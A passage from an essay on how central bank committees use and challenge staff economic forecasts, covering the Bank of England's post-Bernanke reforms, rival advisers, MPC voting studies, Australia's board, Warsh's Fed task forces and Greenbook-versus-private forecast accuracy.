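Some of this advice was familiar, since Stockton had already criticised incrementalism. The Bank of England (2013) had responded to his review by promising a new process with more attention to alternative policies. It published alternative forecasts in two of its quarterly reports in 2015 but did not continue the practice. Reform evidently requires staff with the time and tools to produce more than one forecast.

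Bernanke left open whether the MPC should publish its own forecast of interest rates, which would remove the awkward reliance on market prices. He said little about who should own the economic forecast. In a footnote, he considered the Federal Reserve's arrangement, in which the staff's forecast stays private and policymakers publish their own. He advised against it, mainly because it would end the long collaboration between the Bank's staff and the MPC. He did not assess the option of publishing a forecast under the staff's name, as the European Central Bank does.

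Many outside economists thought this a missed opportunity. Aikman and Barwell collected 28 responses in *The Bernanke Review*, many from former members of the committee or former Bank staff, and found broad support for the principle of a staff forecast. Jack Meaning of Barclays thought it the "cleanest way" to stop the forecast being pulled between informing decisions and explaining them. DeAnne Julius, a former MPC member, argued that it would free members to make better use of their contacts outside the Bank and broaden their debates. Jumana Saleheen of Vanguard saw merit in members publishing their own forecasts of inflation, growth and interest rates. Under these proposals, members would still form their own views but would no longer have to merge them with the staff's. Aikman and Barwell's later summary, *Reactions to the Bernanke Review from Bank of England watchers* (2026), lists staff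 ownership among the questions Bernanke's review did not address.

One economist who did not contribute was more sceptical, and told Aikman and Barwell that what people at the Bank believed about the economy would have led to the same policy in 2021 and 2022 however the Bank presented its forecasts. This is a fair warning about the limits of any of these reforms, because a staff forecast with the same mistaken assumptions would have given the committee the same bad advice.

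### What the Bank has changed

The Bank of England (2024) promised action on all 12 recommendations on the day the review came out, but it has moved gradually. In a speech in October 2025, Huw Pill, the Bank's chief economist and an MPC member, said he was tempted to answer "never" when people asked when the work would be complete. In *Evolving UK monetary policy in an evolving world*, Pill (2025) wanted members to work within a systematic framework that links economic data to policy. They could still depart from it on their own judgment, but they should do so knowingly and be able to explain why.

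The published forecast used to represent the committee's best collective judgement. According to the Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026), it now starts from a staff proposal, and a majority of members has to agree only that it is a reasonable baseline. The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for February reflects this change by opening with the main judgements behind the decision and leaving the central projection until page 54. It also includes scenarios for how the economy could turn out differently and, in an annex, simulations of different policies. The committee voted 5 to 4 that month to keep its interest rate, Bank Rate, at 3.75 percent. The four members who wanted a cut no longer had to share responsibility for a forecast they might disagree with.

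The minutes used to summarise the arguments on each side without attributing them, but they now include a short statement from each member. These statements can reveal disagreements that the vote does not show. In November 2026 all nine members voted to raise rates, eight by a quarter of a point to 4 percent and Catherine Mann by half a point. Danske Bank's *Bank of England* (2026) found that their statements expressed different views about what should happen next.

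The Bank's arrangement is now closer to the American one than Bernanke recommended. Staff propose a baseline forecast, and members give their own views alongside it. Unlike the Federal Reserve, the Bank publishes the baseline immediately. Its members also explain their reasoning in words under their own names, whereas FOMC participants submit anonymous numerical projections.

Greene welcomed most of this in her answers to Parliament in June 2026. She thought scenarios had enriched the committee's discussions, and that the individual statements offered a transparency the collective ones had lacked. Staff now routinely showed members results from several kinds of model, which had been rare when she joined in 2023. But agreeing on one forecast had forced members to use the same framework and language, and she worried that without it they might stop trying to persuade one another. She could imagine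 members choosing the scenario closest to their existing beliefs, voting, writing their 200 words and doing nothing more. To prevent this, she wanted a regular meeting at which all nine would contribute to a collective statement.

Ben Nabarro of Citi had raised a similar concern in Aikman and Barwell's collection, warning that scenarios might help members to "duck" the central questions of strategy. Aikman added that scenarios are hard to check afterwards. If the Bank publishes ranges that it gives inflation a 90 percent chance of falling within, anyone can count how often it does, but no one can show that a scenario with no probability attached was wrong.

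Greene's use of scenarios shows how a member can form a separate view without a separate forecasting department. The conflict in the Middle East had pushed up energy prices, and the Bank had published several scenarios for what might follow. Scenario B assumed fairly small second-round effects, which occur when workers and firms respond to higher prices by raising wages and prices again. Scenario C assumed more extreme energy prices. Greene thought people had become quicker to react to inflation, so she used her own "Scenario M", with larger second-round effects than B but less extreme energy prices than C.

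Bank staff then calculated what would happen if the committee misjudged second-round effects in either direction. If it held rates because it expected the effects to be small, and learned a year later that they were large, inflation would peak higher and stay above target to the end of the forecast. If it raised rates and the effects proved small, output would be very slightly lower and inflation would return to target. Greene concluded that raising rates was the safer choice. The staff had based their calculations on her judgment about how people behave, and anyone who disagreed could see which assumption to dispute.

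Pill also acted on his own view when he voted against cutting rates in August 2024. He thought that British firms and workers might have changed how they set prices and wages, which would make inflation more persistent. The committee cut rates anyway. By October 2025, the Bank expected September's figures to show inflation of 4 percent, roughly 1.5 points higher than it had forecast a year earlier. This seemed to support Pill's view, but he acknowledged that temporary increases in food prices, taxes and regulated charges could also explain much of the overshoot. By February 2026 the committee thought the risk of persistent inflation was receding, and then the energy shock made it impossible to tell who would have been right. Pill is also an awkward example of a member who disagrees with the experts, because as chief economist he is in charge of the staff who prepare the forecast.

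### What the Bank's own evaluation found

In January 2026 the Bank published the *Forecast Evaluation Report*, partly in response to Bernanke's recommendation that staff should identify and explain their errors. The report compared the Bank's forecasts of inflation, growth, wages and unemployment over the previous decade with a survey of outside forecasters and with several models. None of the alternatives would have done better overall. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) also found that the Bank's inflation forecasts were still accurate relative to common benchmarks, despite the large recent errors.

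The largest of those errors came in late 2022, when inflation was more than 8 points higher than the Bank had forecast in mid-2021. The staff estimated what the forecast would have been if they had known about later events, and attributed about half of the error to energy prices and most of the rest to other global developments. The Bank also raised rates by more than its forecasts had assumed, which reduced inflation and made the error smaller.

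The errors after 2022 are more troubling, because such shocks do not fully explain them. The Bank repeatedly underestimated medium-term inflation and wage growth. Part of the reason was probably that high inflation had fed into wages, and the staff thought that how firms and workers set prices and pay might also have changed lastingly. Members had been adjusting the forecasts for stronger wage effects, and their adjustments seem to have been in the right direction but too small. Unemployment forecasts had been too high on average since 2015, and tests showed that the forecasts for growth, wages and unemployment had not fully used the information available at the time.

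The models in the comparison included COMPASS, run without human judgment. The published forecasts did at least as well, which suggests that the judgments added to the models did not make the forecasts less accurate on average. But those judgments came from both the staff and the members, and the evaluation did not compare the published forecasts with what the staff alone would have forecast. The Bank may have the material to make that comparison, since Bernanke found that its staff kept records of the judgments made or changed in each round.

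## The view that a committee needs rival sources of advice

A third view is that the main danger lies in having only one set of experts, and that a committee should have other advisers who can see the same data and have no reason to defend the forecast. Megan Greene, for example, could describe her own scenario for the British economy, but she needed the Bank of England's staff to work out what it implied. This arrangement suits a member who disputes a single assumption, but it is less suitable for one who suspects that the whole model is wrong, because the economists who would have to test that suspicion rely on the model themselves.

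Averaging several forecasts usually improves accuracy only a little, so the case for rival advisers depends more on how much they can help a member with a particular doubt. A second opinion has to be very reliable to change a sensible member's vote. In the earlier two-option example, a member who expected lower inflation than the staff did needed to be about 87 percent sure before voting against a rate increase. Suppose this member thinks the two forecasts are equally likely to be right and asks an analyst to check. If the analyst picks the right forecast nine times in ten and sides with the member, the member can be 90 percent sure and should vote to hold rates. If the analyst is right only four times in five, the member can be at most 80 percent sure and should vote to raise rates whatever the analyst concludes.

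A rival source of advice also has to be independent. An analyst who runs the staff's model on the staff's data will usually agree with the staff, including when the staff are wrong. Kevin Warsh, the Federal Reserve's chairman, worries about a similar problem with financial markets. In the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference* (2026) from June, he calls market prices probably the most important source of information for central bankers. But if investors mostly try to guess what the Federal Reserve will do, prices reflect its own statements. Warsh would rather say less about future interest rates, so that investors pay more attention to the economy and their prices contain information the committee did not already have.

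Rival advisers can also limit the harm from slanted advice. In an earlier example, the staff knew the right rate increase, somewhere between 0 and 1 percentage point, but wanted rates 0.1 points higher than the committee did. Suppose a second group of advisers also knows the right figure but wants rates 0.1 points lower. The committee asks each group for a figure between 0 and 1 and promises to choose the midpoint of the two answers. Both groups will exaggerate. If the right increase is 0.5, the staff will ask for 1 and their rivals for 0, so the committee will choose 0.5. If the right increase is 0.7, the staff will ask for 1 and their rivals for 0.2, so the committee will choose 0.6.

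The committee's choice is never more than 0.1 points from the right one, and its mean squared error is about 0.009, compared with about 0.031 with advice from the staff alone. This result holds only if the rivals know as much as the staff and lean the other way, and the committee keeps its promise. If both groups wanted higher rates, the committee would nearly always set them 0.1 points too high.

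### Economists who work for individual policymakers

At the Federal Reserve, a Reserve Bank president can ask the bank's own research department to criticise the Board staff's forecast before a meeting. The governors have no such departments and rely on the Board staff, so a governor who doubts the forecast normally has to raise that doubt with the people who wrote it.

In the late 1960s and the 1970s, the research department of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis gave the FOMC a rival source of advice. Its economists argued that rapid growth in the money supply was causing inflation, while many economists in Washington put more weight on causes such as wage bargaining. Darryl Francis, the bank's president, took their research to the FOMC and pressed for slower money growth. Most of his colleagues disagreed, and inflation went on rising. The St. Louis economists had identified a serious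 weakness in the prevailing view. The committee turned to controlling the money supply in 1979, but in the 1980s the link between money and spending became too unstable to guide policy.

Votes provide broader but less direct evidence. From late 2005 until September 2024, every dissenting vote on the FOMC came from a Reserve Bank president, and presidents dissented more often for tighter policy than for looser policy. This is consistent with the idea that having their own economists makes presidents more willing to disagree. But the difference could also arise because presidents are appointed differently and governors work in the same building as the chair. Governors have also dissented more often since 2024, although they still don't have their own research departments. Two governors voted for a rate cut in July 2025, when the committee left rates unchanged.

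Votes are also a poor record of what policymakers thought, since someone with doubts may still vote with the majority. The University of Texas' *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) describes a study by Howes and colleagues, who read every FOMC transcript from several decades and recorded each participant's preferred policy and the reasons given for it. The essay stresses how important the chair's leadership is in resolving disagreements. A Reserve Bank president's economists may therefore influence the discussion without changing the president's vote, or give the president a good argument that the chair then overrides.

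The external members of the Bank of England's MPC originally had no economists who worked mainly for them, though they attended the same briefings as the Bank's own executives. In 1999 they pressed for some, and after a public dispute the Bank agreed to set up the External MPC Unit, a small group of economists inside the Bank who work for the external members.

The unit let external members investigate their own questions. By December 2007 its discussion paper series had reached number 20. Its economists could also use data that the Bank kept from the public, including forecasts of the output gap. This gave them an advantage over outside critics, who had to guess at part of the forecast. But a small unit can't produce a complete alternative forecast every quarter, and its economists work in the same institution as the staff whose work they may need to question.

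### Whether outsiders on the MPC vote differently

*Insiders versus Outsiders in Monetary Policy-Making* (Besley, Meads and Surico, 2007), a paper from this unit, is among the best-known tests of whether outsiders make different decisions. It compared the votes of the MPC's internal and external members. Timothy Besley was an external member himself. One reason to expect a difference was that insiders had often come up through the Bank and had different skills and experience. Another was that they might have careers in central banking to protect, while external members left when their terms ended.

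The data covered 122 meetings between May 1997 and July 2007, with 971 votes by 19 members. For each member, Besley and colleagues estimated an equation of this kind:

interest rate voted for = constant + a × (inflation forecast − target) + b × (output gap forecast) + c × (member's previous vote)

The constant allows for members who generally prefer higher or lower rates. The coefficients a and b measure how strongly a member reacts to the forecasts, and c measures how slowly the member changes position. The inflation forecast was for two years ahead, and the output gap forecast was for one year ahead. Both were the Bank's own and assumed constant interest rates, so that investors' guesses about future policy would not affect them. Because the committee approved each new forecast after voting, the equation used only forecasts available before the month of the vote.

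On average, a was 0.32 and c was 0.90, so if the inflation forecast rose by one percentage point, a typical member would at first vote for a rate about 0.3 points higher. If the forecast stayed there, the member would eventually vote for a rate about 3 points higher. Members showed no clear reaction to the output gap forecast once the equation took account of the inflation forecast. Besley and colleagues suggest that members may have cared about the output gap only because it helped to predict inflation.

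Individual members clearly differed, especially in the general level of rates they preferred and in how quickly they changed position. But being an insider or an outsider did not explain these differences, and experience in academia or at the Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, mostly did not either. The exceptions were that members with Treasury experience preferred a different level of rates from the others, and academics reacted differently to the output gap. All the groups reacted to the inflation forecast in much the same way.

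The shared-forecast assumption that Kohn criticised limits what the study can show about rival advice. Suppose an external member's analysts convinced them that inflation would always be 0.5 points lower than the Bank expected. The equation would estimate a constant for that member that was 0.16 lower, as if they preferred lower rates. If the analysts disagreed with the Bank only occasionally, the effect would be part of the variation in votes that the equation does not explain. The result suggests that outsiders reacted to the Bank's forecast much as insiders did, but the outsiders may still have had something to add to it. With only 19 members to compare, the study could also have missed a moderate difference between the groups.

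*The Policy Choices and Reaction Functions of Bank of England MPC Members* found, by contrast, that outsiders reacted differently from insiders to forecasts of inflation and output. It also confirmed earlier findings that insiders chose higher interest rates, voted together more often and were more often on the winning side. It concluded that the committee was biased towards insiders' choices. Insiders win more often partly because they have five of the nine votes, so they prevail whenever they all agree. However good their information is, outsiders can win only by persuading at least one insider.

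*What Do Outside Experts Bring To A Committee?* looked for signs that external members know things internal members do not by comparing members' votes with the interest rates market economists expected. Members with more information of their own should vote against those expectations more often, because they have better reasons to do so. By this measure, external members did have information that internal members lacked. But the paper also found signs that external members might exaggerate their expertise to be reappointed, since voting against the consensus can make a member look well informed.

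This is a problem for any adviser whose job is to disagree. If outsiders gain a reputation by dissenting, a committee can't treat every dissent as evidence that the staff are wrong. It needs to ask what the outsider knows and check later whether events supported the dissent. The paper suggests that committees should probably include outsiders but manage their career incentives. One might add that a single long, non-renewable term is one way to do this. None of these studies separates the effect of the external members' analysts from that of the members themselves.

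### Australia's new rate-setting board

Australia has tried to strengthen the committee itself. Until 2025, the Reserve Bank of Australia's board both set interest rates and oversaw the bank's management. It had nine members: the governor, the deputy governor, the head of the Treasury, and six outsiders, most of them from business. The staff prepared the analysis, and the governor brought a recommendation to each meeting.

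An independent review commissioned by the government concluded in April 2023 that the outside members were not well enough equipped to challenge the governor and staff on monetary policy. Many lacked specialist knowledge, and the job gave them little time to acquire it. The review proposed a separate board for monetary policy, whose outside members would have more relevant expertise, spend more time on the work and have more contact with the staff. It also recommended fewer but longer meetings and more debate about alternative policies.

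The new Monetary Policy Board took over in March 2025. It still has six outside members among its nine, including the economist Renée Fry-McKibbin, who was on the review panel. The Reserve Bank now publishes the vote count, but not how each member voted. In July 2025, the board surprised most forecasters by voting six to three to hold its interest rate at 3.85 percent. The governor, Michele Bullock, said the disagreement was about timing, and the board cut the rate unanimously the following month.

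The July vote shows that members were willing to disagree, but not that they had successfully challenged the staff. The votes were not attributed by name, so outsiders cannot tell whether the minority were outside members or officials, or whether they doubted the forecast or preferred to act sooner. The reform does less than the British one to create a separate source of analysis. It gives the committee more members who can recognise a weak argument, but they still depend mainly on the Reserve Bank's staff to develop alternatives.

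### Warsh's five task forces

The Federal Reserve has recently brought in outsiders to examine its methods. Chairman Warsh announced five task forces in June 2026, less than four weeks after taking office, and asked them to start from first principles, question current practice and consider alternatives. In July, the Federal Reserve (2026) named three outside leaders for each. They include former heads of the central banks of Brazil, India and the United Kingdom, a Nobel laureate in economics and a former chief executive of Walmart.

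| Task force | Outside leaders | What it will examine |
|---|---|---|
| Communications | Peter Fisher, Arminio Fraga, Mervyn King | How the Federal Reserve explains its discussions and decisions |
| Balance sheet | Karen Dynan, Raghuram Rajan, Jeremy Stein | The costs and benefits of its current approach to holding bonds and supplying reserves to banks |
| Data | Raj Chetty, Doug McMillon, Kevin Murphy | How to get better and faster information about the economy |
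| Productivity and jobs | Marc Andreessen, Charles Jones, Asha Sharma | The economic effects of AI and other new technologies |
| Inflation frameworks | Greg Mankiw, Thomas Sargent, William White | What drives inflation and how the Federal Reserve should respond |

Each outside-led task force has the support of two staff members, one from the Board and one from a Reserve Bank, according to Nicolaci da Costa (2026) in *Warsh Task Forces Will Need To Woo FOMC Skeptics*. They supply technical data and explain what the Federal Reserve has already considered. This should keep the outsiders from repeating old work, but it also lets the people whose methods are under review help decide what the reviewers see.

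The task forces on data and inflation bear most directly on the staff forecast. Warsh told reporters in June that many official statistics come from old-fashioned surveys that too few people answer, and that agencies later revise the results. Almost every chief executive of a private company, by contrast, can see what has just happened in the business, he said. He wanted the data task force to look for better private data and ways to improve the official figures. If the official figures are misleading, the staff and anyone checking their forecast could make the same mistake, which a separate source of data might reveal.

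The Federal Reserve's staff, however, already use a lot of private data. Nicolaci da Costa reports that they have had persistent problems with unrepresentative samples and figures that lack seasonal adjustment. If a company's sales usually rise before Christmas, for example, it is hard to tell a normal rise from a sign of faster growth without several years of records. Officials also worry that basing decisions on data the public cannot see would damage trust. New data would do little to create a rival view if only the Board staff had the time and skill to interpret it.

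The task force on inflation has a broader question because it can examine the theories behind the forecast. But Warsh has excluded the 2 percent target from the review until the Federal Reserve has shown that it can meet that target.

Under the timetable, briefings to the committee would begin in September and conclusions would follow by the end of 2026. Little was public by mid-November. On November 3, *Les cinq travaux de Warsh* (2026), from the French economic research institute OFCE, still treated the conclusions as forthcoming. So did Martin Barnes, a former chief economist at BCA Research, in an essay that Kotok (2026) published in *The Fed* on November 12. Warsh reported no findings from the task forces in his opening statement on October 28, according to the Federal Reserve transcript.

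Barnes doubted that some of the findings would be very useful. He thought the Federal Reserve already had access to all the data, and that the current state of the economy was not necessarily a good guide to its future. He expected AI to have large effects in the long run but little bearing on near-term interest rate decisions. If he is right, even independent task forces could leave the staff forecast largely unchanged.

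### A check on the staff, or a tool for the chairman

The task forces could make the committee less dependent on its staff, but they could also make it more dependent on its chairman. Those who consider them a useful check begin by arguing that one is needed. Brookings' *Rethinking Fed operations* (2026) calls the review overdue after five years of above-target inflation, and the most consequential since at least 2012. The Federal Reserve has also struggled to reform itself. According to Kitco's *Warsh task force members get an A at the outset* (2026), proposals to change its communications ended in an internal stalemate in 2025. Outsiders might help settle such disagreements, or at least give both sides new ideas to debate.

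The task forces also cannot impose their conclusions. Warsh said in June that "we're not outsourcing decisions to anybody" and that the committee's nineteen policymakers would decide what to accept. Krishna Guha of the investment firm Evercore ISI told Kitco that major reforms at the Federal Reserve usually need almost unanimous support. Observers quoted by the Associated Press in *Andreessen, Chetty among leaders of U.S. Fed’s new task forces evaluating operations* (2026) thought Warsh chose this method to persuade his colleagues.

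Others suspect that Warsh wants to steer them. The FXStreet opinion article *A lousy start for the new Fed chairman* (2026) called the task forces an affront to the staff and a "back-door way" for him to gain authority by hand-picking advisers who would defer to him. Some reporting supports this concern. Nicolaci da Costa found that other FOMC members had little say in designing the task forces or choosing their leaders, and that the leaders' prestige should give Warsh leverage. Warsh said he had discussed the five subjects with his colleagues at the June meeting, but he announced them the day it ended. OFCE notes that he did not say whether he had chosen them alone.

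The choice of leaders supports both readings, depending on the panel. Warsh has long criticised the Federal Reserve's large bond holdings, yet he appointed Jeremy Stein, who argued in 2016 for keeping them large. Raghuram Rajan, on the same panel, has warned about the dangers of repeated bond buying. Appointing two people with such different views suggests that Warsh wanted more than support for his own position. They are unlikely to endorse it easily, and Nicolaci da Costa expects the panel to recommend keeping the existing framework for bank reserves.

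The panel on productivity looks less balanced. Before he became chairman, Warsh argued that faster productivity growth was a reason the Federal Reserve could lower interest rates. If AI lets companies produce more with the same workers, the economy can grow faster before prices start to rise. All three of the panel's leaders have ties to companies that develop AI or invest in it. Andreessen is a venture capitalist, Sharma is an executive at Microsoft, and Jones is at the AI company Anthropic while on leave from Stanford University. Axios' *Fed task forces are led by outsiders with chops* (2026) describes Andreessen as optimistic about AI's potential to create jobs and says Jones sees a productivity boom under way.

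The panel's leaders may well be right, and they know things about AI that few central bank economists do. But a panel whose leaders lean the same way as the chairman is less useful as a check on him. The staff would need to test the panel's conclusions as carefully as the panel tests theirs, and in particular to ask when the extra output will arrive, since building data centres adds to demand immediately. Warsh acknowledged in June that the increase in supply might take longer and that economists find it harder to measure.

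In a note quoted by Axios, Guha and his colleague Gang Lyu said they thought the choice of experts leaned somewhat towards people who disagreed with current practice, but that each panel was serious and broadly balanced. Some lean is reasonable in a review of the staff's methods, because a panel of people who already agreed with the staff would add little. Analysts quoted by GDN Online expected the group to help Warsh's credibility with his colleagues, even though some members shared his doubts about large bond holdings or guidance on future rates.

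Economists in a Reserve Bank's research department or the External MPC Unit can help a particular member with a particular doubt, meeting after meeting. The task forces answer questions that the chairman set, report to the whole committee, and should mostly finish by the end of the year. A governor who doubts the staff's inflation forecast in 2027 will have no task force to call on, though one of them could recommend a permanent source of advice.

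A chairman can also influence the committee more directly, by deciding what it discusses. At the June 2026 meeting, policymakers considered a single proposal on interest rates instead of comparing several, as they usually did. Warsh said this had deepened the discussion, and the vote was unanimous. But members had no worked-out alternative to compare with the proposal. The Reserve Bank presidents could have asked their own economists to prepare one, while the governors would have had to ask the Board staff.

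## Whether the staff forecast better than outsiders

A committee has good reason to accept its staff's forecast if the staff know more than anyone else it could consult. Private forecasters are the obvious comparison, since they sell their predictions to banks, companies and investors and risk losing customers if they are often wrong. The Board staff forecast inflation clearly better than these firms until about 1990. Their lead then shrank and had probably disappeared by the early 2000s, although economists disagree about the timing and even more about the cause.

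### The Romers' test

Much of the staff's reputation comes from a study that Romer and Romer circulated in 1996 and published in revised form in 2000. They compared Greenbook forecasts from November 1965 to December 1991 with forecasts from three private sources. Blue Chip surveys about 50 banks, corporations and consulting firms each month, and its forecasts were available from 1980. Data Resources, a company, made two or three forecasts a quarter, and these went back to 1970. The Survey of Professional Forecasters, which the Philadelphia Fed now runs, has come out every quarter since late 1968.

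Most of the Romers' tests used the GDP deflator, which measures the prices of everything a country produces. The consumer price index (CPI) covers what households buy, including imports. The Romers preferred the deflator partly because forecasts of it went back further, and partly because the CPI included interest rates until 1983, which made it awkward for studying monetary policy.

They wanted to know whether a private forecaster would have gained from seeing the staff's numbers. For each horizon, from the current quarter to more than a year ahead, they estimated this equation:

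outcome − private forecast = a + β × (staff forecast − private forecast)

The left-hand side is the private forecaster's error, and β is the share of the gap between the two forecasts that the private forecaster should have closed. Suppose the private forecast is 5 percent, the staff's is 4 percent and a is zero. The best prediction is then 5 percent if β is 0, 4.5 percent if β is 0.5, and 4 percent if β is 1. In general, the staff's forecast gets a weight of β and the private one gets 1 − β, so a β of 1 means discarding the private forecast.

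For horizons beyond the current quarter, β was typically between 1 and 1.5, and almost all the estimates were statistically significant at the 99 percent level. The estimates for the current quarter were smaller. A β above 1 means that the best prediction was further from the private forecast than the staff forecast was. In the example, a β of 1.5 would make the best prediction 3.5 percent.

The published article ran a full combination regression. *Revisiting the Greenbook's Relative Forecasting Performance* (Hubert, 2014) summarises the result as a weight near one on the staff's forecast and essentially zero on the private one. *Reconsidering the Fed's Inflation Forecasting Advantage* (Guisinger, McCracken and Owyang, 2022) describes it the same way.

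The Romers checked whether a single episode explained their result. In the early 1980s, when Paul Volcker's Federal Reserve brought inflation down, the staff correctly predicted a sharp fall and private forecasters did not. But β stayed at about 1 when the Romers left out October 1979 to December 1984. It also changed little when they put the staff at a disadvantage by using the previous month's Greenbook. They then tested whether the staff's forecast would still have been useful to someone who had several private forecasts. It would not have been for the current quarter, but it deserved a weight of about 0.7 one quarter ahead and close to 1 further ahead.

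For economic growth, the staff also knew things that private forecasters did not, but the estimated weights on the staff forecasts varied more. Some were well below 1, so the private forecasts were still useful. The staff were much better at estimating growth in the current quarter, perhaps because the Federal Reserve compiles the index of industrial production.

### How the lead shrank after 1991

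The Romers' data ended just as American inflation was settling down. D'Agostino and Whelan (2008), in *Federal Reserve Information During the Great Moderation*, added ten more years. They compared the staff with the Survey of Professional Forecasters and ran the combination regression separately for the periods before and after the end of 1991. These are the weights for inflation, again measured by the GDP deflator:

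| Quarters ahead | Staff, 1974–91 | Private, 1974–91 | Staff, 1992–2001 | Private, 1992–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1.03 | −0.07 | 0.75 | −0.22 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.25 | 0.92 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 1.18 | −0.13 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 1.57 | −0.53 | 0.28 | 0.34 |

In the first period, the staff's weight was highly significant at every horizon. In the second, it was clearly significant only for the current quarter and the next. At the one-year horizon, which matters more for setting interest rates, neither forecast had a significant weight. D'Agostino and Whelan also used a rolling ten-year window and found that the staff's advantage at that horizon declined steadily from the early 1990s, so the result doesn't depend on where they split the sample.

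The staff did worse on growth. Between 1992 and 2001, their year-ahead forecasts were less accurate than always predicting that the economy would grow at its past average rate, and the difference was statistically significant. Private forecasters also did slightly worse than this rule, but not by a statistically significant margin.

Hoesch, Rossi and Sekhposyan (2019), in *Has the Information Channel of Monetary Policy Disappeared?*, extended the comparison to 2015, using Blue Chip forecasts and windows of 60 meetings, or about seven and a half years. Until the early 2000s, the staff's inflation and growth forecasts for the current and next quarters contained information that Blue Chip's lacked, but this advantage then faded as well. The study found only occasional evidence of an advantage at two to four quarters ahead, though its data started in 1984 and so missed most of Volcker's disinflation.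 The staff kept an advantage in estimating current unemployment and interest rates throughout the period.

Guisinger and colleagues found an even sharper change. The staff's weight for inflation four quarters ahead fell from 1.18 in 1980–1993 to 0.10 in 1994–2016, when the private forecast's weight was −0.19. The constant in the later regression was 2.05, so if both forecasters predicted 2 percent inflation, the regression predicted about 1.9 percent, and if both predicted 3 percent, it predicted about 1.8. In the later period, neither forecast was much use for telling high-inflation quarters from low ones a year in advance.

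### Smaller errors but no significant weight

Hubert (2014) looked at much the same years as D'Agostino and Whelan but reached a more favourable conclusion about the staff. He also found that the staff's weight became insignificant after 1991. But for inflation four quarters ahead, the staff's mean squared error between 1992 and 2001 was 0.75, compared with 1.30 for private forecasters, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. He found no real difference between their growth forecasts from 1981 to 2001.

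D'Agostino and Whelan's own figures show the same pattern for inflation. A year ahead, the staff's mean squared error was 39 percent lower than the private forecasters' before 1992 and 36 percent lower afterwards. The absolute gap between the two errors fell from about 1.6 to 0.4 because both became much smaller.

One forecast can be more accurate than another without the regression showing it. Suppose the private forecast is always 0.6 points higher than the staff's. If the staff's forecast is right on average, the private forecast's mean squared error will be higher by 0.36. Subtracting 0.6 from the private forecast would make it as accurate as the staff's, and the regression's constant makes that correction. Something like this may have happened in the 1990s, when private forecasters were slow to believe that inflation would stay low. Hubert estimates that between 1974 and 2001 they overpredicted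 inflation by about 0.5 points on average, compared with 0.3 for the staff.

The accuracy figures are a better guide for a committee at the time than a regression run years later. Its members in 1995 could not have known how much to subtract from the private forecasts, because the regression estimates that amount from the whole decade's errors.

Inflation hardly moved in the 1990s, so the regressions also had little variation from which to estimate the staff's advantage. Hubert's estimate of the staff's weight four quarters ahead was 0.39, with a margin of error from about −0.6 to 1.3. That range includes both the Romers' result and no advantage. D'Agostino and Whelan's evidence therefore shows that the advantage became hard to detect, but not that it disappeared.

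The staff's lead in accuracy does seem to have faded eventually. Hoesch and colleagues also compared squared errors, and found that the staff's advantage over Blue Chip at two to four quarters ahead weakened in the late 1990s. Chudik and Martínez García of the Dallas Reserve Bank compared forecasts of inflation over the next year, using windows of 100 forecasts. They found that the staff were more accurate in the early part of the sample, but that Blue Chip generally had smaller errors from the deflation scare of the early 2000s onwards. The studies differ in their methods and in the private forecasts they use for comparison, but together they suggest that the staff's lead in accuracy lasted about a decade longer than the early regressions implied.

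### The longest comparison

The Dallas study compares the largest number of forecasts, 318 from July 1980 to December 2019. The mean squared error was 1.63 for the staff, 1.58 for Blue Chip and 1.54 for the average of the two. Chudik and Martínez García call this near parity. The result is slightly worse for the staff than it looks, because Blue Chip often came out a few days before the staff's forecast, when slightly less data was available.

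These three figures are also enough to estimate what the Romers' test would have shown. The mean squared error of an average depends on how often the two forecasters miss in the same direction:

average's error = ¼ × (staff's error + Blue Chip's error + 2 × average product of the two misses)

For the average's mean squared error to be 1.54, the average product has to be about 1.48. If the constant is zero, β is then:

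β = (1.58 − 1.48) / (1.63 + 1.58 − 2 × 1.48) = 0.4

Over the whole period, the best forecast would have put about 40 percent of the weight on the staff forecast and 60 percent on Blue Chip. The Romers would have put at least 100 percent on the staff. The sample includes the 1980s, when the staff did better, so the best weight on the staff forecast in the later years was presumably below 40 percent.

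The denominator, 0.25, is the average squared gap between the two forecasts. They typically differed by only about half a point, while each typically missed actual inflation by 1.3 points, so the private forecasters also failed to foresee most of what the staff missed. Averaging the two would have reduced a committee's typical miss from 1.28 to 1.24 points. That gain is worth having because Blue Chip is cheap, but it would rarely change a decision. The staff can also forecast what would happen to inflation if the committee raised rates, which a survey average can't show.

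Because the forecasts overlap, even this long sample can't precisely rank the staff against Blue Chip. A rough calculation that treats the sample as about forty separate years gives a margin of error of about 0.4 on the difference between their mean squared errors. The staff's true mean squared error could be anywhere from a quarter lower than Blue Chip's to a quarter higher.

The staff and Blue Chip differed more in their large misses. In the 5 percent of cases where inflation most exceeded the forecast, it did so by at least 2.17 points for the staff and 1.60 for Blue Chip. One in ten staff forecasts was too high by at least 1.84 points, compared with 2.04 for Blue Chip, though the cutoffs for the worst 5 percent of these overestimates were almost equal. A committee that mainly feared an inflation surge would therefore have had some reason to prefer Blue Chip. But 5 percent of the 318 forecasts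 is only about 16, and with eight meetings a year, these could all have come from two bad years.

### Why the Romers and the Dallas study can both be right

The two studies overlap only from 1980 to 1991. The first 15 of the Romers' 26 years predate the Dallas sample, and the last 28 of the Dallas sample's 39 years come after the Romers' data end. The studies also measure inflation differently. In the table of mean squared errors, the first four rows are for inflation in a single quarter a year ahead, and the last is for inflation over the next four quarters, so the error levels in the last row are not comparable with the others.

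| Study | Period | Measure | Staff | Private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D'Agostino and Whelan | 1974–91 | GDP deflator | 2.47 | 4.04 |
| D'Agostino and Whelan | 1992–2001 | GDP deflator | 0.71 | 1.10 |
| Hubert | 1992–2001 | GDP deflator | 0.75 | 1.30 |
| Hubert | 1992–2001 | CPI | 3.59 | 3.82 |
| Chudik and Martínez García | 1980–2019 | CPI | 1.63 | 1.58 |

Hubert found that between 1992 and 2001 the staff's mean squared error was 43 percent lower than the private forecasters' for the GDP deflator but only 6 percent lower for the CPI. Hubert suggests that private forecasters may have paid most attention to consumer prices, which their customers cared about, while the staff were better at forecasting the other prices in the deflator. Another likely reason is that consumer prices jump with the price of petrol and food. Neither group can predict those jumps a year ahead, so they add the same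 large error to both sets of forecasts.

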